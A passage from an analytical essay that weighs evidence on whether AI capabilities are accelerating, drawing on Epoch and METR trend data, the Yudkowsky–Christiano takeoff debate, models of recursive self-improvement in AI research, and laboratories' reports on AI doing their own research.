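Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a later and more thorough analysis, fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off gain, after which progress was two to three times as fast.

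In Epoch's table of scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. Ordinary models were improving by 6 points a year, so o1-mini was about 5 points, or ten months, ahead of their trend. Progress then sped up by 8 points a year, and within eight months this faster growth had added more than the initial jump. For a forecast that covers several years, the change in slope therefore matters more than the jump.

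It is unclear how general the acceleration is. The three measures that show it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. The fourth, WeirdML, gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and its scores rose in a straight line. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

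The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because several accelerating curves predicted the later data nearly as well as the two straight lines did. These curves and lines hardly differ over six months, but one of the eight candidates was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. A feedback loop in AI research is also only one possible cause of any acceleration in the data.

The choice of baseline affects estimates of the trend's slope as much as estimates of a jump's size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. The top score rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 looks slow, and almost any later progress looks like acceleration. GPT-4 may be a better candidate for a jump than Astra, since a model far ahead of the trend should keep its lead for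 a long time. Epoch's scores from before 2023 are too uncertain to estimate the size of that jump.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures tasks in a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and about every 196 days since the series began in 2019. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 17, 7 and 3.6. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the harder 80 per cent horizon. Doubling times should be quoted with their starting year because the choice of year changes the estimate so much.

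Epoch also analysed METR's data and found a 40 per cent speed-up in October 2024, far less than comparing doubling times of 196 and 89 days would suggest. In March 2026, METR reported that a correction to its modelling lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. With an 89-day doubling time, a 20 per cent reduction equals about a month of progress.

METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in 2026 it placed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Above that level, it would be hard to tell a jump from a steady climb or a slowdown. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. ARC-AGI-3 saturated in about six months, if results with the company's own harness count.

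### Chimpanzees and missing ingredients

Past trends can't rule out that general intelligence behaves differently from bridges or chess programs. Yudkowsky's best-known argument that it does, set out at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, and the human brain has much the same general layout as the chimpanzee's but is three to four times as large. Humans have built cities and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. A modest change in the brain had enormous practical results, and Yudkowsky thinks a modest change in an AI system could too.

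Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and that whatever technological ability they have is a by-product. Once human ancestors came under selection for abilities that support culture and tool-making, many easy improvements were available. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems more useful with every model, so they should already have made most of the easy improvements.

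The AI Impacts data gives this reply some support. Sixteen of its trends track product features that were not the main goal of the work, such as the size of ships, and these had 73 jumps between them. Six others are closer to what people were trying to achieve, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and these had two jumps, neither of them large. Six trends is a very small sample, but the difference is in the direction Christiano's argument implies.

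Yudkowsky also thinks an AI system may lack some crucial ingredient until quite late, when all the other parts are in place. Adding it then makes them work together at a much higher level. Christiano again argues that slightly worse versions will usually come first, in this case a crude form of the ingredient or a clumsy way of doing without it, and that many teams will improve on them step by step.

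Reasoning models are the nearest thing to a recent test. Training models to reason at length was a new ingredient, and it produced a step up in capabilities, as Yudkowsky's argument suggests. But the step was equal to ten months of progress on Epoch's index, and it spread quickly. Four months after o1-mini came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7, about 3 points higher than o1-mini. That fits Christiano's picture better, though it doesn't show that the next new ingredient will follow the same pattern.

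Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about one question that has since been settled. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that Christiano gave AI less than an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so the result is modest evidence for his side. It is weaker evidence that capabilities jump, because faster but steady progress would also have brought the gold medal forward.

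Even a smooth curve would not settle the dispute. The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that extending a steady line for another year or two often works. But the site's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which event in the world. This argument about thresholds would stand even if every benchmark rose in a straight line.

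### Emergent abilities

Language models once seemed to offer direct evidence of sudden gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3's smaller versions could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

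Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring produced much of the effect. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If errors on each digit are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is the accuracy per digit raised to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all five digits are right |
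|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

In arithmetic, a model's accuracy per digit can climb steadily while its score for fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden rise mostly disappeared. They found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

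Later work found that some sharp rises in ability remain when the scoring rule changes, and that some of those can be predicted a short way ahead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain value, even with scores that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. They could sometimes use this to predict when the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

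For a structural forecast, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A company can't use an accounting program that gets four digits out of five right. Schaeffer's result means the forecaster should track accuracy per digit to see the change coming, and the share of fully correct answers to estimate when companies will start using such a program.

### Before calling something a jump

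Forecasters should write down the baseline before the new result arrives, including which data points it uses, what curve it follows, and on what scale, because these choices can greatly change how large a jump appears. The ship Great Eastern was about 400 years early compared with a straight or exponential trend in ship size. But naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and against that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early.

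It also helps to convert each measure's result into months ahead of trend, as with Astra, and to include at least one broad index and one test that is far from its ceiling. If only one measure moves, the harness, effort setting and scoring rule are the first things to check. If several move together by a year or more, that is good evidence of a jump and, based on the AI Impacts cases, some reason to expect a steeper slope as well.

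A model can gain an ability well before its release, especially if a company withholds the model from the public. Suppose a laboratory improves steadily by 14 points a year and normally releases a model every three months, each 3.5 points better than the last. It then releases nothing for a year, and its next model is 14 points better. That looks like a jump four times the usual size, but the AI Impacts method gives a jump of zero, because 14 points is one year of progress at the usual rate and one year has passed. It would also give zero if the laboratory had gained all 14 points in the first week and kept quiet for the rest of the year, so a forecaster would need the dates of the laboratory's internal tests to tell the two cases apart.

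## Modelling how AI research could speed itself up

A feedback loop in AI research could partly explain the faster progress since 2024. As in Bostrom's equation, such a loop keeps accelerating if the extra research that better AI can do outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements, and fades if it doesn't.

Many recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

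dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. In AI, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs only half the computing power to train an equally good model. L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers working at the same time make only 1.5 times as many improvements. β (beta) measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. A fuller version also has a constant for each researcher's productivity.

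Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each tenfold gain in A cuts the growth rate to 40 per cent of what it was. To keep the growth rate steady, a company would need 4.6 times as many researchers for every tenfold gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to sustain their growth.

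### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI can do the research as well as people can. The amount of research labour then equals computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting L = C × A into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the exponent on A is above one, the growth rate rises as A rises, even with no new chips. That happens whenever λ is larger than β. The table shows two cases with λ = 0.6, fixed computing power and an assumed first doubling time of 12 months:

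| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate after a tenfold gain in A | 1.6 times as high | 0.63 times as high |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| Time for a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 20 years |

The human population grew somewhat like the β = 0.4 case for most of the past two thousand years, because more people found more ways of producing food. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The last doubling ended in 2000, and the population is far from on track to double again by 2040. People chose to have smaller families, which no equation fitted to the earlier doublings would have predicted.

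The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the AI version of the equation describes an explosion of labour and not of intelligence, since the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but never cleverer. He therefore treats it as something of a lower bound. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worry instead about overestimates. They think Jones's equation is probably misleading when forecasters apply it far outside the conditions in which anyone has observed research, because real projects need computing power and can't be split among unlimited numbers of workers.

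These papers define r differently. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.2 in the β = 0.4 case. Forethought defines it as the growth rate of outputs divided by the growth rate of inputs, which in Jones's equation is λ/β, or 1.5 for the same case. Both versions equal one when λ = β, but they differ everywhere else. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a median of 1.2 on Forethought's scale, which would be 1.1 on Ord's if λ were 0.6.

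### Adding up the loops

Jones's equation assumes a particular form for the relationship between inputs and progress. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to derive a more general condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even though human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay the same. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed.

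Efficiency affects later progress by two routes. It makes the next improvement harder or easier to find, and it raises the capabilities of the AI systems that look for improvements. To get the strength of a loop, a forecaster multiplies the elasticities along it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the loops add up to more than one:

(effect of efficiency on improvements) + (effect of efficiency on capabilities × effect of capabilities on improvements) > 1

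With β = 0.4, the direct effect is 0.6. Suppose 1 per cent more efficiency yields 1 per cent more AI research capability, which yields 0.6 per cent faster improvement. The sum is 0.6 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.2, the same as the exponent in the table. If only half of each efficiency gain reaches research capability, the sum is 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9, and the loop fades even if AI does all the research. Good's intelligence explosion therefore also requires the sum to exceed one.

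The condition doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. If one index rises by twice as many points as another for the same gain in efficiency, each of its points corresponds to half as much extra research, so the product doesn't change. The elasticities are hard to measure, but Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the loops are still too weak to sustain acceleration but are getting stronger. Elasticities can also change as AI improves, so a sum above one today may not stay above one.

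### What could hold the loop back

A bottleneck is an input that is hard to replace, and so limits the whole process when its supply grows slowly. Human labour could be one if AI does most research tasks but lacks the judgement to choose promising projects. Suppose people need one day to choose an experiment and nine days to carry it out. If AI does the nine days' work instantly, they become ten times as fast. Further improvements in AI won't make them any faster until it can also help with the choice.

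Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, concludes that experiments would probably limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. But AI could get more out of the same chips by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale, or working on improvements that don't need large experiments. The interviews suggest overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster.

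AI researchers also need computing power for inference, which means running the model. If a cleverer model needs ten times as much computing power per hour of work, the laboratory can run only a tenth as many AI researchers on the same chips, so their work has to be good enough to make up for the smaller number.

Data might be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, such as better filtering of training text. They also cite a 2024 analysis that concludes most algorithmic progress lets developers get more from the data they have. If Millidge is right, AI would have to produce good new training material as well as better code. That should be easiest where computers can check the answers.

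The last bottleneck is computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training computing power multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of computing power. If training computing power is 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten. Raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company has more computing power.

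Algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, which is some evidence for a weaker version of this. But researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different methods, so the bottleneck may be weaker than the past pattern suggests.

### Growth spurts and narrow gains

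AI will probably speed up some parts of model-building much more than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. A tenfold gain there cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and another tenfold gain cuts it only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the feedback loop is strong at first, then weakens as the process that AI can't improve comes to use nearly all the computing power.

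A low limit on possible gains has the same effect. If a laboratory's code already runs its chips at half their maximum efficiency, better programming can at most double that efficiency. An early burst of progress from AI programmers is therefore weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, particularly if most of the gains come from this kind of optimization.

The abilities that speed up AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow", may also differ from the "broad" abilities that affect the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. An AI system could become extremely good at making algorithms more efficient without getting much better at running a warehouse or treating a patient.

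Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on whether efficiency gains keep improving them as much. In the earlier case where the loops add up to 1.2, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes efficiency grow 1.6 times as fast. If the same tenfold gain also halved the effect of further gains on broad abilities, those abilities would improve at about 80 per cent of their earlier rate while AI research accelerated. Anyone forecasting that AI research will take off should therefore state whether the forecast includes the wider economy. Progress in AI research could also spill over into broad abilities, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

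### Software, chip design and chip production

All the calculations so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to the same limit, doubting that AI could build better chips fast enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI might still improve dramatically through better software alone.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates this software loop from two hardware loops. In one, AI designs better chips and better machines for making them. In the other, AI and robots build more of the factories that produce chips. An intelligence explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip technology together, or on all three, which Forethought calls a full-stack explosion.

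These loops correspond roughly to the present sources of progress. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply to about 11. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to progress 2.2 times as fast as it does now to maintain that pace. A software explosion could therefore be well under way before AI as a whole improved any faster than it does today.

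A software loop that would fade on its own can still contribute to an explosion. In Forethought's version of r, the β = 0.8 case has a value of 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues add further loops, in which better AI brings in money for more computing power and data. These loops would need to add more than 0.25 to bring the total above 1, the threshold for an explosion. AI companies already use their better models to raise money, which they spend on chips. But someone who expects an explosion only with the help of chip factories should expect something closer to Cotra's slow scenario.

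### Why the length of each cycle matters

When the exponent on A is above one, the curve is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote, a date at which A would become infinite. In the β = 0.4 case, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Few if any researchers believe this would happen, but some use the hyperbola because it might accurately describe part of the path before some limit takes over. Fitting one to data still produces such a date, and a rate of progress that rises without limit as the date approaches.

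Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. For example, if the number of zeros in A doubled each year, A would go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. In smooth equations like Jones's, this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of assumptions. It is much more common in models that include the time each cycle of improvement takes.

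A laboratory must design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If A instead grows continuously under the same rule, it reaches infinity after one generation, by which time the step-by-step version has only doubled. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many steps happen before any date and each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite at every date, even under the most explosive rule.

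An asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the faster computers speed up the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the infinite series takes four years in total.

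If no doubling can take less than three months, the fourth doubling ends after 45 months, and computers then become 16 times as fast every year. This is still extremely rapid, but it is ordinary exponential growth. Ord thinks such a limit is likely, because improvements to chip-making machines can take decades and improvements to training take months. Changes to the software around a model may take only seconds, but they affect too little of the research process to continue for long on their own.

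He considers it plausible that an explosion would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Genewein and colleagues also expect limits to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve, but they don't know when that would begin.

For policy, whether growth has an asymptote probably matters less than how short a generation can become. A hyperbola and Ord's curve may look alike until generations approach their minimum length, and a 16-fold gain each year would already be hard for a government to handle. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an asymptote is coming. Growth that keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and so on, has no asymptote, though its first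 few months may look like the start of a hyperbola.

Some measures could reach infinity harmlessly. A system with an infinite METR time horizon, for example, would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it could still be worse than people at learning new skills or having original ideas.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number for how many new infections each case causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for improvements in AI research:

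R = χ × a / σ

Here a is the extra research productivity that an improvement in AI could bring. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain left after testing, human review and the rest of the development process. σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above one, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below one, the effect shrinks with each cycle.

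In the β = 0.4 case, a is 0.6 and σ is 0.4. If nothing is lost in development, R is 1.5, the same as Forethought's r. If half the benefit is lost because people can't review AI-written experiments quickly enough, R falls to 0.75. Better review procedures could start a self-amplifying loop without any change in the AI.

Burtsev's number also distinguishes fast progress from self-amplifying progress. In his simplest model, a company that spends more on researchers and chips improves its AI faster, but R stays the same. A company can therefore advance rapidly with R below one, or have R slightly above one for some time before its progress looks unusual. This makes a steep benchmark curve poor evidence of whether R is above or below one.

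The length of the development cycle also limits growth. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year, however much research the company does. With a three-month cycle, the limit is about 5. Ord and Burtsev reach similar conclusions from different equations, which is some reason to trust the result, though both assume that improvements feed back into research only after a delay.

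R can also fall below one again as a research approach runs out of ideas. Burtsev uses an illustrative scale on which 0 is today's capability, 1 is the most the present approach can achieve, AGI is at 0.5 and superintelligence is at 0.8. On his assumptions, σ is 2 at the start, 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence. If the numerator, χ × a, stays at 5 (an invented value), R falls from 2.5 to 1.25 and then to 0.5. The loop therefore still amplifies improvements at AGI but no longer does so at superintelligence. A scientific breakthrough could extend the scale and restart the loop.

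R may also need to be measured across laboratories rather than within one, because improvements spread through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, so neither could sustain amplification alone. If every improvement in one also leads to an improvement 0.4 times as large in the other, equal gains in both lead to further gains 1.1 times as large (0.7 + 0.4), so the pair is self-amplifying. Estimates based on one company's internal data could miss this.

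### How fast a fading loop can be

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that fully automating AI research would greatly speed up progress even if the loop were too weak to sustain acceleration. We can test this with the β = 0.8 case. If the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate before automation, efficiency grows at 0.75 times that rate. After automation, the research workforce grows as the company buys chips and as the software gets more efficient. If the supply of chips grows as fast as the number of human researchers did, efficiency eventually grows at 3 times that rate, which is four times as fast as before automation.

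Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* uses the same reasoning but allows for the share of research that depends on experiments. A loop with strength r below one multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1−r), and further gains come from faster growth in the number and quality of AI researchers. With his quick best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast. If software and computing power each account for half of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

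This speed-up depends on a growing supply of chips. If that growth halved after automation, efficiency in the β = 0.8 case would improve only twice as fast as before, instead of four times as fast. If the supply stopped growing, there would still be an initial burst of progress, but progress would then gradually slow towards nothing.

Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year when automation suddenly gives a laboratory 30 times as much research labour, and computing power stays fixed from then on. With λ = 0.6, the growth rate of efficiency jumps 7.7-fold. In the first year, the laboratory makes as much progress as it would have made in 4.5 years at the old pace. In the second year it makes 2.2 years' worth, and by the fifth, less than one. The 30-fold increase is invented, but the example shows that a fading feedback loop can produce several years' worth of software progress before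 the slowdown becomes obvious.

Automation is unlikely to arrive so suddenly. If earlier AI tools had already given the laboratory ten times its original research labour, full automation would only triple that amount, and the growth rate would rise 1.9-fold. Much of the speed-up would come before full automation, the milestone forecasters were watching. The earlier tools would also have used up some of the easier ideas.

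The remaining question is how much extra labour helps when experiments are scarce. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory that uses as much computing power in total as a present-day company, but has far fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress than the company should also expect a huge, fast AI workforce to make much more.

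The comparison is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. Today's research methods developed at companies with a certain ratio of people to chips, so a company that suddenly lost most of its people and time would be using methods that didn't suit it. That mismatch would partly explain its poor results, so they needn't mean that adding labour brings an equally large gain. An automated laboratory would have to find methods suited to abundant labour and scarce chips, though its AI researchers could work on that problem.

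The speed-up could also be small if AI systems gained difficult new skills only when a company trained a new model. Even if they thought hundreds of times faster than people, they might have to wait months for the next model before they could solve a problem that required such a skill.

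## Estimating how strong the feedback is now

AI feeds back into AI research in four steps. Laboratory staff use AI, the AI makes them faster, faster research improves algorithms sooner, and better algorithms produce better models. Laboratories publish many figures about their use of AI but very few about the later steps, which determine whether progress accelerates.

A large speedup in programming can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Suppose AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code, and programming takes a tenth of the time it used to. If programming once filled 40 per cent of a researcher's day (an invented figure), the researcher now works 1.56 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, total effort rises by only 16 per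 cent. Growth rates estimated by Genewein and colleagues imply that algorithms supply a little under half of present AI progress. So even if algorithms improved 16 per cent faster, models would improve only about 7 per cent faster.

How much additional researchers would improve algorithms is especially hard to predict. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Dario Amodei's remark that a laboratory's human researchers find enough improvements each year to get four times as much from the same computing power. With ten times as many researchers, most of them AI, that factor could rise to 40 if many easy improvements remain undiscovered. It could also be 8, or only 4.8 if people had already found most of the practical ones. In all three cases, the laboratory could truthfully report that AI did nine-tenths of its research.

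### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to quantify the whole feedback chain by estimating how much research productivity rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration requires a rise of at least 15 per cent, and they roughly estimate the actual rise at 9 per cent.

The threshold depends partly on the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples each year. Research effort combines staff with computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort also triples, which gives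 a return of 1.

The threshold also depends on how much efficiency raises the index. Among the models in Epoch's data, 1 per cent more training computing power is associated with a score about 0.065 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount. For the loop to sustain itself, that rise must increase research effort by 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent per point.

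The figure of 0.065 fits recent history fairly well. It implies that a yearly tripling of efficiency would add about 7 points, and that the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in computing power for training would add between 9 and 10.5. Together these come to about 16 to 17.5 points a year, somewhat more than the 14 that Epoch measures.

The return to research is much less certain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely. This table recalculates the threshold for the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples each year:

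| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, the threshold would be below 9 per cent and self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort were also growing tenfold a year, the return would again be 1 and the threshold 15 per cent.

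### Where the 9 per cent comes from

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Studies at the time disagreed about whether AI made engineers faster, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Epoch's index. If the productivity multiplier rose from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, it grew by about 9 per cent per point, compounded. At 15 per cent per point, it would have risen to more than 9.

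Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. The staff survey also measures people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, even a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

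The paper also describes another way to estimate the same quantity, but lacks the data to use it. A forecaster would multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by the value of having better ones instead of more of them. By an older estimate, an extra index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old model. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would then require spending at least half the research budget on running AI researchers. If the share were only 10 per cent, an extra point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The estimate combines separate studies of different tasks and model generations, so it could be far off for current systems.

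These corrections lower the estimate, but the original figure could also be too low, because 9 per cent is an average over 16 points and the gains may have come late. Suppose staff doubled their productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last 4 points would have raised productivity by 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

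Two of the paper's co-authors, who work at METR, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a METR research note. They think the most uncertain relationship in the chain is how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. They also don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up software progress. At 9 per cent a point, 1 per cent more efficient algorithms lead to about 0.6 per cent more research effort. By the formula in Davidson's calculator, 1/(1−r), software progress would then eventually run about 2.4 times as fast as it would if better AI did not help research. At 3 per cent a point, it would run about 1.2 times as fast.

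### What the laboratories report

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. By its own figures, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic accepted into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that accepted code per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code had become the new constraint. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, since one short change can matter more than thousands of routine lines.

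Anthropic's index of automated research is more relevant. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" refers to level AL4 on the scale described earlier, at which AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

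If the work that Claude leads once took 26 per cent of staff time and now takes none, and nothing else has changed, staff are about 1.35 times as fast. A fourfold gain would need large savings in the work that people still lead or share with Claude. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

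Another Anthropic test compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in research with those of the company's researchers. Human judgement could be a bottleneck in such decisions. As Cunningham and colleagues report, Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. If that result holds for bigger decisions about which projects to pursue, the loop could strengthen considerably.

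OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

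An agent's workday may produce much more or much less than a person's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the 3.1 figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human still had to intervene at least once. An AI classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

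OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with these usage figures. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. Computing power still seems to be scarce. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the chips allocated to experiments with that class of model fell by 59 per cent within a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. That is what one would expect if researchers had more experiments than chips to run them on, in which case extra AI labour would help less.

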